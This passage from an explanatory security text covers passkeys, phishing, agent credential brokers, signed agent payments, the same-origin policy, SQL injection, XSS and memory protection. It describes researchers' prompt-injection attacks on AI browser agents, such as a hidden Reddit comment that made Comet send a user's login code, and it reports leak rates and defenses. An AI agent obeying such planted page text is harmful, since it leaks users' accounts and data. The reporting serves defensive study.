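Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, argues that reported attacks on passkeys break something around them, such as the browser, the device or the application. He writes that no report has found a flaw in the cryptography, but he advises companies to pay special attention to fallbacks. Ulqinaku and colleagues also say that their attack exploits no weakness in the standards. Accounts can still be hijacked, however, when one of the surrounding parts fails.

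A service can remove the weaker login option. Google's Advanced Protection programme, for people at high risk such as journalists and political campaigners, accepts only security keys at login. Google's ordinary login challenges are less strict, but failing a strong challenge still does not entitle a user to a weaker one. Both policies lock some legitimate users out of their accounts, at least temporarily. Helping those users by hand is expensive, so Ulqinaku and colleagues doubt that Advanced Protection could easily extend to millions of people.

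### Phishing on the genuine site

A key checks which website is requesting a login. Phishers now also use genuine websites, where they get victims to approve the wrong thing.

Device-code phishing works even against login keys that check the website. Televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard let people log in by entering a short code on their phone or computer. The attacker starts such a login on their own machine and sends the code to the victim with a pretext, such as an invitation to a meeting. The victim enters the code on the real site and, if asked, touches their security key. The key signs because the site is the correct one, and the site then logs in the attacker's machine.

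Consent phishing uses apps that ask for access to an account, as a calendar app might. The attacker creates an app and persuades the victim to let it read their email. The provider's own page displays the request, and the victim, who may already be logged in, clicks to accept. The app then gets its own access and never needs the password or the key.

Other attackers steal cookies. After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a cookie, a piece of data that identifies the user on each later request. Somebody who copies it can often use the account without logging in. Lang and colleagues assumed that malicious software on the user's computer could take any cookie. They distinguished between copying a session, which lets the attacker in from anywhere at any time, and riding one, which works only while the user is active. A site can limit the attacker to riding by requiring a touch of the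 key for each new session.

These techniques work just as well on people who use one-time codes, so their spread doesn't prove that security keys drove phishers to them. But an attacker whose target has a security key and no fallback login method has only these techniques left. Some of them have structural fixes too. An organisation that doesn't need device codes can switch them off, and it can let only administrators approve new apps.

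### How widely people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) reports that 5 billion passkeys are in active use. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least some accounts. Among 1,400 people who make decisions about logins at large organisations, 68% said their organisation was deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for employees.

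Measures of actual use are much lower. In October 2025, the FIDO Alliance published data from nine companies that had offered passkeys for one to three years, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On average, 93% of accounts could have a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of logins used one. Dashlane (2026), which makes a password manager, found that passkeys account for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leader in its ranking. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* that passkey logins in Dashlane's data have doubled.

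Workplaces show a similar gap. Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows* reports that 93% of organisations have at least started moving to passkeys, but only 13% have deployed them at scale. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by Yubico, which makes security keys, and the login company Okta, in which 43% of security professionals still logged in to work with passwords.

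Even these figures overstate the protection from phishing. A person who adds a passkey but keeps the password has a more convenient login, but a phisher can still ask for the password. The relevant number is the share of accounts with no weaker way to log in, which must be lower than the share with a passkey.

### Credentials that an agent cannot give away

Agents need credentials too, and a developer who puts a password into the model's conversation creates much the same risk as giving one to a human user. An attacker can inject an instruction to send the password to a stranger or type it into a lookalike page.

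The nearest counterpart to a security key is a credential broker, a program outside the model that stores each secret with the destinations registered for it. The model requests a login but never receives the password. The broker checks where the request is actually going and supplies the password only if the destination matches. If an injection sends Ana's agent to bamk.com, the broker supplies no password because none is registered for that address. A password manager makes the same check, but its owner can bypass it by copying the password out of the vault, which the model can't do with a broker. The password manager 1Password announced a similar feature for browser agents in 2025.

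Agents often use access tokens instead of passwords. A token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service as proof of permission. The issuer can restrict a token to one service by writing that service's name into it, and other services must then reject it. If an agent connects to a malicious weather service, the service receives a token naming only itself, and the user's mail provider will refuse that token if the service tries to use it there. Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has required services that use its authorisation scheme to reject tokens issued for other services.

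Passwords and ordinary tokens are weaker than a security key in one respect, because they still work after someone copies them. A security key sends out only a signature on a single challenge. Anyone who steals an agent's token for a mail provider can use it there until it expires. Keeping the token out of the model's conversation removes one way of stealing it, but the software that holds it still needs protection.

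Agents could in principle use passkeys, but the standards assume a person is present to approve each login. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents should authenticate and act for users. Its leaders include people from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Okta. The group is developing phishing-resistant ways for users to delegate authority to agents, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) describes the underlying problem as one the industry had not yet solved at scale.

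### Signed permission to pay

Payments are further along. Finextra's *Deep Dive Mastercard Verifiable Intent vs Visa Trusted Agent Protocol* observes that online shops have relied on a customer being there to click "buy". That assumption fails when an agent shops alone. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*, the parties to a sale now want to know whether the customer authorised it, whether the agent followed instructions, and whether anyone can prove it afterwards.

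Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses a signed record of what the user approved. In the version Google first published in 2025, a user who is present can sign the finished shopping cart, including its items and total price. For a later purchase, the user can sign instructions in advance, with limits such as a maximum price. The companies handling the payment can check the signature and compare the purchase with the record. If an injection causes the agent to attempt a $900 purchase when the user signed for at most $100, software that never read the injection can detect the mismatch.

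Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, serves a similar purpose and is compatible with AP2. Google and Mastercard have contributed their designs to a second FIDO working group, which is using them as the starting point for a common standard. The group's chairs are from Visa and Mastercard.

### A valid credential for an unwanted action

Binding a credential to a destination proves where a request is going, but not that the user wanted it. Lang and colleagues acknowledged a version of this limit in their own device. Because the device has no screen, a user may touch it to confirm a bank transfer without seeing the real amount, which an attacker has altered on the user's computer.

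An attacker who targets an agent doesn't need to secretly alter anything. A broker would have supplied the right credential to the right mail provider when OpenAI's test agent sent the resignation letter, and a token valid only for that provider would have worked as intended. The attack resembles session riding, except that the attacker needs no software on the user's computer because the agent carries out the attacker's instructions.

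An agent can also send data to the wrong recipient on the right website. A file-sharing service stores the attacker's folders at the same address as the user's, so an agent can copy private documents into the attacker's folder while contacting only a registered website.

Signed payments narrow the gap because the signature covers some of what the user wanted as well as where the money goes. How much they narrow it depends on what the user signs. If Ana authorises any pair of running shoes under $100, a dishonest shop can plant text in its product page that gets her agent to buy a poor pair for $99, and the purchase still meets every condition she signed. If she signs for one particular pair from one shop at a stated price, an attacker can do very little, but she has to be present for each purchase and read what she signs.

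## Isolation between websites, and agents that browse across it

A security key relies on the browser to report which website is asking for a login. Browsers use the same information to keep websites apart. Under the same-origin policy, a page from one website generally can't read a page from another, so people can open a hostile page beside their bank's without exposing their account. But an agent that browses for the user can read both pages, and text on the hostile page may get it to take an action on the bank's website.

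Netscape introduced the same-origin policy in the mid-1990s with Navigator 2.0, the first browser to run JavaScript. JavaScript let web pages contain small programs, called scripts. Without some limit, a script on one page could have read whatever the user had open in another window. The policy grew piecemeal as browsers gained features, until *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) set out its principles in the internet standard RFC 6454.

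### How browsers compare origins

Two addresses have the same origin if their scheme, host name and port all match. The rest of the address, such as the path to a particular page, makes no difference. Some addresses compare with http://example.com/ as follows:

| Address | Same origin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| http://example.com/path/file | Yes | Only the path differs |
| http://example.com:80/ | Yes | 80 is the default port for http |
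| http://example.com:8080/ | No | Different port |
| https://example.com/ | No | Different scheme |
| http://www.example.com/ | No | Different host name |
| http://example.org/ | No | Different host name |

The scheme matters because plain http has no encryption. Someone who controls a Wi-Fi network can alter a page that arrives over http. If that page shared an origin with the site's https pages, the attacker could use it to read them.

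Barth gives the example of a university that puts students' personal pages at example.edu and its grading system at grades.example.edu. The host names differ, so a student's page can't reach into the grading system. But all the students' pages have the same origin, so the browser doesn't protect them from one another. Barth says origins are this coarse partly for historical reasons.

### What a page may do to another site

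A page generally may not read information from another origin unless the other site opts in. It may embed material from other origins, including images and style sheets. It can also display another site's page inside a frame, though its scripts can't read the frame's contents. A script loaded from another origin runs with the full authority of the page that loaded it. A page may also send information to any origin, because a browser that blocked this would also block ordinary links.

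Suppose Ana is logged in to her bank and opens bamk.com in another tab. A script on that page cannot read her balance. She doesn't have to recognise the page as hostile, and the browser never asks her whether to allow the access. Her bank can let other sites read its data, but a phisher can't talk Ana into granting that permission. She can still copy her balance and paste it into the other tab herself, because the browser's same-origin policy restricts scripts, not users.

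### Forged requests and the cookie default

Letting pages send information to other sites left a gap. Browsers used to attach a site's cookies to every request for that site, whichever page triggered it. While Ana was logged in to her bank, a hostile page could submit the bank's transfer form with the attacker's account number filled in. The bank would receive a valid cookie and move the money. The hostile page couldn't read the bank's reply, but the transfer didn't depend on that. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, and it makes the browser a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

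Developers can prevent cross-site request forgery by putting a secret random value in each form and rejecting any submission that lacks it. A hostile page cannot read another site's form, so it cannot learn the value. But this protects only the forms where the developer remembered to add the value.

Browser makers later changed how cookies work so that protection no longer depended on each developer. A website can give a cookie an attribute called SameSite, which controls whether the browser sends it with requests that come from other sites. At first, browsers still sent cookies without the attribute with requests from any site, so only websites whose developers knew about it benefited. In 2020, Chrome began treating unmarked cookies as if they had the setting "Lax". With that setting, the hostile page's transfer form reaches the bank without Ana's cookie, so the bank doesn't treat the request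 as hers.

The new default needed several exceptions:

- Ordinary links still carry cookies, since people would otherwise arrive at every website logged out. A bank that moved money whenever somebody followed a link would still be vulnerable.
- Services that have to work inside other websites, such as some embedded payment forms, can opt out by marking their cookies "None".
- Chrome sent unmarked cookies with form submissions from other sites for the first two minutes after a website set them, because some login systems would otherwise have failed.

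SameSite also groups addresses more broadly than the same-origin policy does. It treats www.example.edu and grades.example.edu as one site, so a page on one can still forge requests to the other. Even with the exceptions, Google paused the change for several months in 2020 to avoid breaking essential websites during the pandemic. Not every browser adopted the default, so careful developers still use secret values.

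In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of processor flaws that could let a script read other data held by the program running it. If the browser handled two websites in one process, a script from one could potentially read the other's data without making a request that the same-origin policy would check. Chrome responded with site isolation, which gives each site its own process. This meant rebuilding some familiar features. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) mentions that developers had to reimplement the search for a word within a page, because one page could now span several processes.

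### How an agent crosses the boundary

The same-origin policy lets the user read any page and copy from one to another, and a browsing agent can do the same because it acts in the user's place. The model keeps what it reads on different pages in a single conversation, and it clicks and types while logged in as the user. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, with such an agent, the policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

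*Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, demonstrated the problem in August 2025 on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib work at Brave, which makes a competing browser. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a login code. It then opened the user's Gmail, read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker watching the thread could have used them to take over the Perplexity account.

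No script read anything across origins, so the same-origin policy had nothing to block. Perplexity released a fix within two days of Brave's report, but a retest showed that it was incomplete. A later version appeared to work, but testing after Brave published its findings showed that Comet was still partly vulnerable.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports similar flaws in several browsers, which it does not name. It compares the attacks to cross-site request forgery, because the agents automatically use the user's cookies. SameSite is unlikely to help, since an agent can open a website just as the user would. Unlike a forged request, an attack on an agent can also show the attacker the reply, because the agent can read it and pass it on. In one test, the agent opened a service where the user was logged in, found the user's name,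 and put it into a web address that it then tried to visit. Restricting the agent to approved websites did not reliably prevent such leaks. The testers also got data out through Google searches for unusual terms that a website owner can monitor.

A hostile page can do harm even if it contains no instructions for the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Comet answered questions using facts from pages the user had visited earlier. A page posing as Ana's bank could leave a false phone number in the agent's memory, and the agent might give her that number weeks later. The researchers tested only whether Comet recalled what earlier pages said, using harmless statements about animals.

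### Tests of agentic browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined seven browsers in January and February 2026. Four could read frames from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet. On Atlas, they built a working attack in which a page stole content from a frame inside it. The attack also worked in reverse, so a malicious advertisement could steal content from the page around it.

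The other three refused the researchers' simple injections because of how the models were trained. The browsers would not have stopped the attack if a better injection had succeeded. Claude for Chrome was potentially the most dangerous, because it could run its own scripts inside any website.

Brave's assistant, Copilot in Edge, and Firefox's AI mode were safer largely because they did not read frames or act on pages. In a University of Washington announcement, Roesner called the new browsers "a big step back for browser security".

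*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) measured how often agents leak data between websites. In each run, the agent first did a task involving private details on one imitation website, such as a pharmacy or an airline. It then visited another, such as a Reddit thread, that contained an injected instruction to write those details there. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly what the attacker wanted.

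ChatGPT Atlas leaked the private details in 99 of 150 runs. The researchers had to operate Atlas by hand, so they ran each pairing of websites only three times, but they could test open-source browsers more thoroughly. In one of these, BrowserOS running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, handwritten injections on the Reddit pages succeeded 3% to 42% of the time, depending on which website held the details. When a program refined the injections by trial and error, they succeeded 31% to 73% of the time.

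BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. The researchers embedded one website in a frame on another and asked the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box. The agent copied private content from the frame every time. It leaked nothing when it visited the two websites one after the other, with no frame or injection.

### Browsing without the user's logins

An injection can't use Ana's bank login if the agent doesn't have it. Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser session, without the user's cookies or history, so that the agent isn't logged in to the user's accounts. ChatGPT Atlas had a similar setting. Its agent could see personalised pages only after the user switched it to logged-in mode, though that choice then persisted.

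A logged-out agent, however, can't answer Ana's email or reorder her groceries. Trail of Bits suggests letting users log in again inside the agent's session when a task requires it. Logging in again is a nuisance, but it exposes one account instead of all of them. Chaikin and Sahib likewise argue that an agent doesn't need access to the user's email just to summarise a Reddit discussion.

A logged-out agent can still leak whatever the user has typed into the chat. It can also mislead the user. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a document got the agent to report that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

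### Limiting each task to relevant sites

Google's design for Chrome lets the agent use the user's logins but limits where it can go. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins for each task. The agent can read pages from origins on the first list, and can read, click and type on pages from origins on the second. The browser does not show the model the contents of frames from any other origin.

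When the planning model requests access to a new origin, a separate gating function determines whether that origin is relevant to the task. The function receives no web page content, so injected text can't reach it directly. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of a Reddit thread, and someone has left a comment there telling the agent to open her Gmail. The comment might fool the planning model, but the gating function should reject Gmail as irrelevant to the summary.

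A stolen password or code can also leak when the agent opens a model-generated web address that contains it. To prevent this, a fixed rule in Chrome's design lets the agent open model-generated addresses only if they are already publicly known.

The browser can check whether an origin is on a list, but deciding whether it belongs there takes judgment. The design moves that judgment from a model that reads untrusted text to one that doesn't. This should make attacks much harder, though Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that Google has not explained how the gating function determines relevance or how well it withstands malicious input. Chrome's first version also simplified the design by tracking only the second list. This probably explains why, a few weeks after Parker described hiding irrelevant frames, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent could read frames from other origins.

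Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that does not require judging relevance. The browser records the origin of everything that enters the conversation. While the record is empty, the agent may contact any website. Once the record contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. Once there are two or more, the agent may not contact any website, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

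### Separate agents for separate sites

Site isolation gave each website its own process, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest similarly giving each origin its own agent. The agent that read the hostile Reddit comment would then have no access to Gmail, and the Gmail agent would never see the comment. They offer this as a direction for research and have not built it.

Some part of the system would still have to combine the agents' results, and an attacker could hide instructions in whatever passes between them. A paragraph of text leaves much more room for that than a bare price does. Each agent would also need its own separate memory. Atlas and Comet did not share the current conversation between tabs, but both could draw on saved conversations, so information from one website could still turn up on another.

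### Tasks that need several sites

Many ordinary tasks require an agent to carry information between websites. An agent might add a recipe's ingredients to a basket at a grocery shop, or gather laptop specifications from several retailers into a note-taking app. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 56 harmless tasks on imitation websites, and 22 of the tasks require moving information from one origin to another.

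Comparing prices is a simple example. The agent finds a product at one shop and has to type its name into another shop's search box, so merely being allowed to read the second shop isn't enough. The proposed limits handle this differently:

| Limit on the agent | Effect on comparing prices |
|---|---|
| Logged-out session | Works, except for prices that only members can see |
| Chrome's origin lists | Works if the gating function lets the agent type on the second shop's website |
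| Trail of Bits' rule | Fails, because the agent can't contact the second shop after reading the first |
| SOPGuard | Works, but the user has to approve sending the product's name |

SOPGuard, a defence that Wang and colleagues built for BrowserOS, records the origin of each piece of data and asks the user before the agent writes that data to a different origin. It eliminated the leaks in their main tests and increased running time by only 2% to 6%. However, it returns the decision to a person, who may approve the wrong request. It also relies on the model itself to identify which pages new text was based on, and injections designed to confuse this step succeeded slightly more often than the original injections.

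Zverev and colleagues tested SOPGuard on a task much like the price comparison, in which the agent had to check whether a discount on a speaker was genuine. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, although only a product name passed between websites. Users who see many such requests may stop reading them.

Some legitimate tasks are hard to distinguish from attacks by looking only at the origins involved. If Ana asks her agent to log in to a service that emails her a code, the agent has to read the code in her mailbox and enter it on another website. The agent in the Comet attack also took a code from the user's mailbox to another website. The two cases differ in the task the user requested, which Chrome's gating function takes into account and a simple comparison of origins does not.

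### Attacks within one site

An attacker may not need to cross origins. *Prismata* (2026) gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow from an online shop. The attacker has planted instructions in one of the shop's product reviews that trick the agent into revealing the shopper's credit card details. Any list of relevant websites would include the shop, and the review has the same origin as the checkout page.

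Zverev and colleagues tested a similar attack on an imitation social network. The agent received a direct message with instructions to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. SOPGuard allowed this because the data stayed on the same website, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

Zverev and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 attacks to evaluate their own rival defence, which labels individual parts of a page instead of whole origins. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, because in most of the attacks the test let the attacker dictate the model's actions as soon as the model read the injected text. Nearly half the attacks also stayed within one origin by design, and SOPGuard was never meant to stop those.

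Genuine permission pages are vulnerable too. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes browser agents that follow text on a page and authorise access the user never mentioned in the task, much like the human victims of consent phishing. It proposes adding a check on the server that grants access, which would not require changing the model.

The same-origin policy has never separated people who publish on the same website, such as students with pages on one university's site. Websites that publish strangers' comments therefore make sure the browser displays each comment as text and never runs it as a script. This does not protect an agent, because the text of a comment can still redirect the model reading it.

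## Database queries and web pages whose structure is fixed in advance

A browser displays a stranger's comment as text only if the website's programmers have prepared it correctly. If they forget, the browser may run code in the comment as part of the page. Database queries have the same problem, but it is simpler to fix.

### How input becomes part of a query

Most websites keep their data in a database and retrieve it with queries in a language called SQL. Suppose an online shop looks up a customer's orders by joining three pieces of text:

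```
"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

When Ana enters her name, the database returns the orders whose customer is Ana. But an attacker can enter `' OR '1'='1` instead, and the joined text becomes:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '' OR '1'='1'
```

In this attack, called SQL injection, the attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the input as part of the condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders.

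Programmers can try to clean the input, for instance by marking each quotation mark as part of the name. The US agencies CISA and the FBI warn in *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) that such cleaning is brittle and that attackers can often get around it. A Japanese list of new vulnerabilities, 脆弱性ウォッチ's *2026年12月5日の脆弱性* (2026), includes an example in Net::WoRMS, a programming library that turns records of marine species into SQL commands. The library cleaned text by rules that differ from standard SQL. It also inserted values that were supposed to be numbers without checking them, and an attacker can add SQL to such a value without using a quotation mark.

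### Sending the value separately

With a parameter, the programmer writes a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?
```

The database parses this command, or works out its structure, before it receives the name. If the attacker enters the same text as before, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. The manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, shows how a program prepares a command with question marks in place of the values and supplies the values when it runs the command.

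A filter has to recognise dangerous input, so it fails against tricks its author did not anticipate. With parameters, no one has to recognise dangerous input, because the database parses the command before the value arrives and does not parse the value as SQL. The command therefore keeps the same structure whatever the attacker types. This guarantee holds only if the database receives the command and the value separately. Some libraries imitate parameters by cleaning the value and inserting it into the query, and these are only as reliable as their cleaning.

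A parameter can't stand for the name of a table or column. PostgreSQL's manual says that substitution inserts data values and cannot change which database objects a command refers to. If a shop lets customers choose which column to sort by, the programmer has to put that column's name into the command itself. The safe way is to compare the customer's choice with a fixed list and use the matching name from the list. FacturaScripts, an accounting program, instead accepted field names from outside and put those containing brackets into its queries without cleaning them. 脆弱性ウォッチ rates the severity of the resulting flaw at 9.9 out of 10.

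Parameterising a query also does not establish that the user is allowed to see the result. If Ana replaces her order number with a stranger's, a correctly parameterised query will return the stranger's order unless the application checks whose it is.

### Why SQL injection is still common

MySQL, another popular database, has supported parameters since 2004. Yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, up from third a year earlier. (MITRE is an American non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses.)

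The main reason is that most programming languages make parameters optional. The manual page for PHP's *pg_query_params*, a function that sends queries to PostgreSQL, advises programmers to always pass users' input as parameters. But the function accepts the query as an ordinary string, so a programmer who joins input into it gets no error. The program also works in testing unless someone tries malicious input. If a programmer handles each query correctly 99.9% of the time, a program with 500 queries has a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake.

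A single SQL injection flaw can expose many organisations. In 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p used one to steal data through MOVEit, a product that companies use to transfer files. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security company Emsisoft's count of 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people affected.

According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the number of recorded SQL injection flaws rose by almost 1,000 in a year. Neither this rise nor the ranking shows that programmers are getting worse. MITRE had changed its counting method, and the share of records in which the publisher stated the type of weakness had risen from 53% to 67%. The ranking also covers new flaws across all kinds of software, without adjusting for how much software there is. Only four of the SQL injection flaws behind the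 2025 ranking were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 20 for a related weakness that lets attackers run operating system commands.

CISA blames the survival of such old weaknesses on the culture of software companies. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that 41.5% of entries in the catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have been among MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA and the FBI want manufacturers to make parameters the default in their programming libraries and to check for them whenever a developer submits code.

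### How Google made parameters compulsory

Google has gone further and made it impossible to write an unsafe query by accident. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains the method. Kern, a security engineer at Google, also wrote *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*.

The difficulty is that a string is just a sequence of characters. Once a program has joined a user's input to a query, nothing in the result shows which part came from the user. Google therefore gives trusted queries a type of their own, called TrustedSqlString. A type tells the compiler what kind of value to expect. The method works as follows:

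1. The database function accepts a TrustedSqlString and rejects an ordinary string.
2. Programmers can create a TrustedSqlString only with a few approved functions, which take text from trusted sources such as the program's own source code.
3. A user's input does not exist until the program runs, so those functions can't accept it. The programmer has to pass it as a parameter.
4. If the programmer joins the input to the query anyway, the code does not compile.

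The compiler checks the type of every query, however rushed or forgetful the programmer is, though it can't determine whether a query is dangerous. When the check fails, the error message can point to the safe alternative. Kern considers this more effective than a compulsory training course because the advice arrives when the programmer needs it.

Some code needs the underlying unsafe function, if only to build the safe one. The compiler allows this only in modules on a central list, and security experts review each module before adding it. They read the whole module, since a line elsewhere in it may make the risky one unsafe. This review deliberately slows programmers down. Kern argues that an organisation can sustain it only if the safe libraries cover almost everything its programmers ordinarily need.

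The method relies on programmers meaning well. A programmer could get around it by writing out a list of every character in the source code, then assembling a user's input from that list one character at a time, and the compiler would accept the result as trusted. Kern reports that this is not a significant problem at Google, because trusted programmers are very unlikely to write something so obviously wrong. A coding agent that has followed an injected instruction might write such code, although the compiler would still catch the agent's ordinary mistakes.

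### Scripts hidden in web pages

Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is the web page's version of SQL injection, and it ranks first on MITRE's list. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern give the example of a search page that takes the visitor's search term from the web address and repeats it on the page. An attacker creates a link to the genuine site with a piece of HTML, the language of web pages, as the search term. The HTML describes an image that doesn't exist and a script to run when the image fails to load. When a victim follows the link, the page inserts the HTML and the victim's browser runs the script.

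The same-origin policy doesn't help, because the script runs as part of the genuine page and has that page's origin. On a bank's website, such a script could read Ana's balance and send it to the attacker.

Web pages are harder to protect than queries. A browser usually receives a page as one piece of HTML in which text and code are already mixed. The right way to clean text also depends on where it will appear. In a paragraph, the program must convert the angle brackets that mark HTML tags. In a link, it must also block addresses that begin with "javascript:", since clicking one can run code. A programmer also may not know whether someone else's code has already cleaned the text.

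Google's page templates automate this decision. The template software works out where each blank falls in the page and cleans the inserted text accordingly. For scripts that change a page after it has loaded, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe a compiler that rejects the browser functions most open to XSS. Programmers instead use safe replacements that accept only special types such as SafeHtml. As with queries, only approved functions can create values of these types, and experts review requests for exemptions.

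Google also proposed a web standard, Trusted Types, that moves the check into the browser. When a website turns on Trusted Types, the browser rejects ordinary strings in functions that could run them as code. The check therefore covers scripts from other companies that never passed through the website's compiler.

### Google's results

*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* reports that around 2014, Google typically found tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application such as Gmail. By 2024, the yearly number was in the low single digits for all applications built on its safer frameworks combined. Part of the remaining risk came from old components that Google had exempted from the rules. Kern gives an average of less than one XSS report a year across hundreds of applications combined, over several years. There had been no SQL injection reports in more than a decade across the hundreds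 of applications that use the safe database functions.

These are Google's own figures, and they leave out flaws that nobody reported. But Google has paid outside researchers millions of dollars for reporting XSS flaws in its products, so many people have been looking. Luck or more careful programming also can't easily explain a fall from tens of flaws per application to almost none.

The running costs are modest because one small team of security engineers maintains the libraries and checks for web development and supports many thousands of programmers. A smaller company would spread the cost of building such a system over fewer programmers, but it could adopt an existing framework.

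### Trusted Types outside Google

Programmers without Google's libraries have found Trusted Types difficult. For *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues asked 13 people in 2022 and 2023, most of them professional web developers, to add it to a small web application. Like most websites, the application used services from other companies, including Google Analytics and widgets from Facebook and Twitter. Participants had to write functions to clean HTML, scripts, and the addresses from which the page loads scripts.

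The task was hard even after the researchers simplified it. Two people who tried an earlier version did not come close to finishing, so the researchers removed a map and a comment system and supplied some of the code. In the main study, only seven of the 13 participants produced a secure function for HTML. Those seven used an existing cleaning library, while every function that participants wrote themselves was easy to bypass. Some of these functions removed only the tag that normally introduces a script, so the trick with the missing image still worked.

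Several participants then also used their HTML function to clean scripts. This gave no real protection, and it broke the application's advertisements by altering the "less than" sign in their code. One participant asked GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, to write the functions, and its code contained the same mistake.

Scripts were the hardest part because there was no general way to tell another company's legitimate code from an attacker's. Roth and colleagues bypassed every cleaning method participants proposed. Other companies' code also caused failures participants could not easily fix. For a time, Twitter's widget created a frame that inherited the Trusted Types rule but not the cleaning functions, so the widget stopped working.

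After the exercise, ten of the 13 thought less of Trusted Types than before. Five of them mainly objected to the amount of work, especially in an existing application where they might have to restructure old code or replace outside services. Three said they would consider Trusted Types only for private projects.

The study was small, and participants had only about an hour and a half to learn an unfamiliar system. But they also faced a task that most Google programmers never have to do, because experts at Google write the functions that decide which HTML is safe and everyone else uses them. In the study, the browser enforced the use of a cleaning function, but each participant had to write that function, and a mistake in it could undo the protection for the whole website.

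### When an agent writes the query

A shop might give its customer service agent a tool that runs any SQL command the model writes. Parameters would help little, because an injected instruction can influence the whole command, not just one value. Under Google's rule, the database would reject all the model's queries, because their text comes from neither the program's source code nor any other trusted source.

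The shop could instead offer a tool that runs a fixed query to find a customer's orders and takes the customer's name as a parameter. The model would still read instructions and data as one text, so an injection might get it to request a different customer's orders, but the injection could not turn that request into a command to delete them. The shop can also prevent the wrong lookup by taking the customer's identity from the login session instead of from the model.

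A fixed query answers only the questions its programmer foresaw. An analyst who wants an agent to explore sales data needs it to write new queries. The database can still limit the damage if the agent's account is read-only and covers only the tables the analyst may see.

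## Memory that cannot be both written and run, and the model's context

Parameters stop a stranger's text from becoming part of a database command. In programs written in C and similar languages, a stranger's input can similarly become part of the running program. Processor designers dealt with this by separating code from data in memory, and several research groups are trying to do the same inside language models.

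### How a buffer overflow works

When a program calls a function, the computer saves a return address, which records where the program should resume once the function finishes. This address often sits close to the space where the function keeps its input. Suppose a function reserves 64 bytes for a customer's name and copies in whatever the customer typed, without checking the length. A longer input runs past the reserved space and overwrites the return address:

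| Place in memory | Ordinary input | Attacker's input |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes for the name | "Ana" | Machine instructions |
| Return address | A location in the main program | The location of those instructions |

When the function finishes, the processor jumps to the saved address and runs the attacker's instructions. Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and a single missing length check can cause it.

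### Making data non-executable

Operating systems divide memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes, and set permissions for each one. Under the rule W^X (short for "write xor execute"), a page may be writable or executable but not both. The page that holds the customer's name has to be writable, so it can't be executable. If a return address points there, the processor raises an error instead of running the attacker's instructions, and the operating system normally shuts the program down. This protection works even if the programmer forgets the length check.

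The idea existed decades before it was widely used. The Burroughs 5000, a computer introduced in 1961, tagged its memory so that programs could not modify code or execute data. Most later computers had no such tags. OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, introduced W^X in May 2003. Microsoft added its version, Data Execution Prevention, to Windows XP in August 2004, though by default it covered only essential Windows services.

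With support in the processor, preventing memory from being both written and run does not measurably slow programs. Windows had let programmers label memory pages as executable for years before ordinary PC processors enforced the labels, and most programmers had labelled them correctly. Windows could therefore enforce the rule on old programs with few failures, although Microsoft had to update its own .NET software.

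### Attacks that reuse existing code

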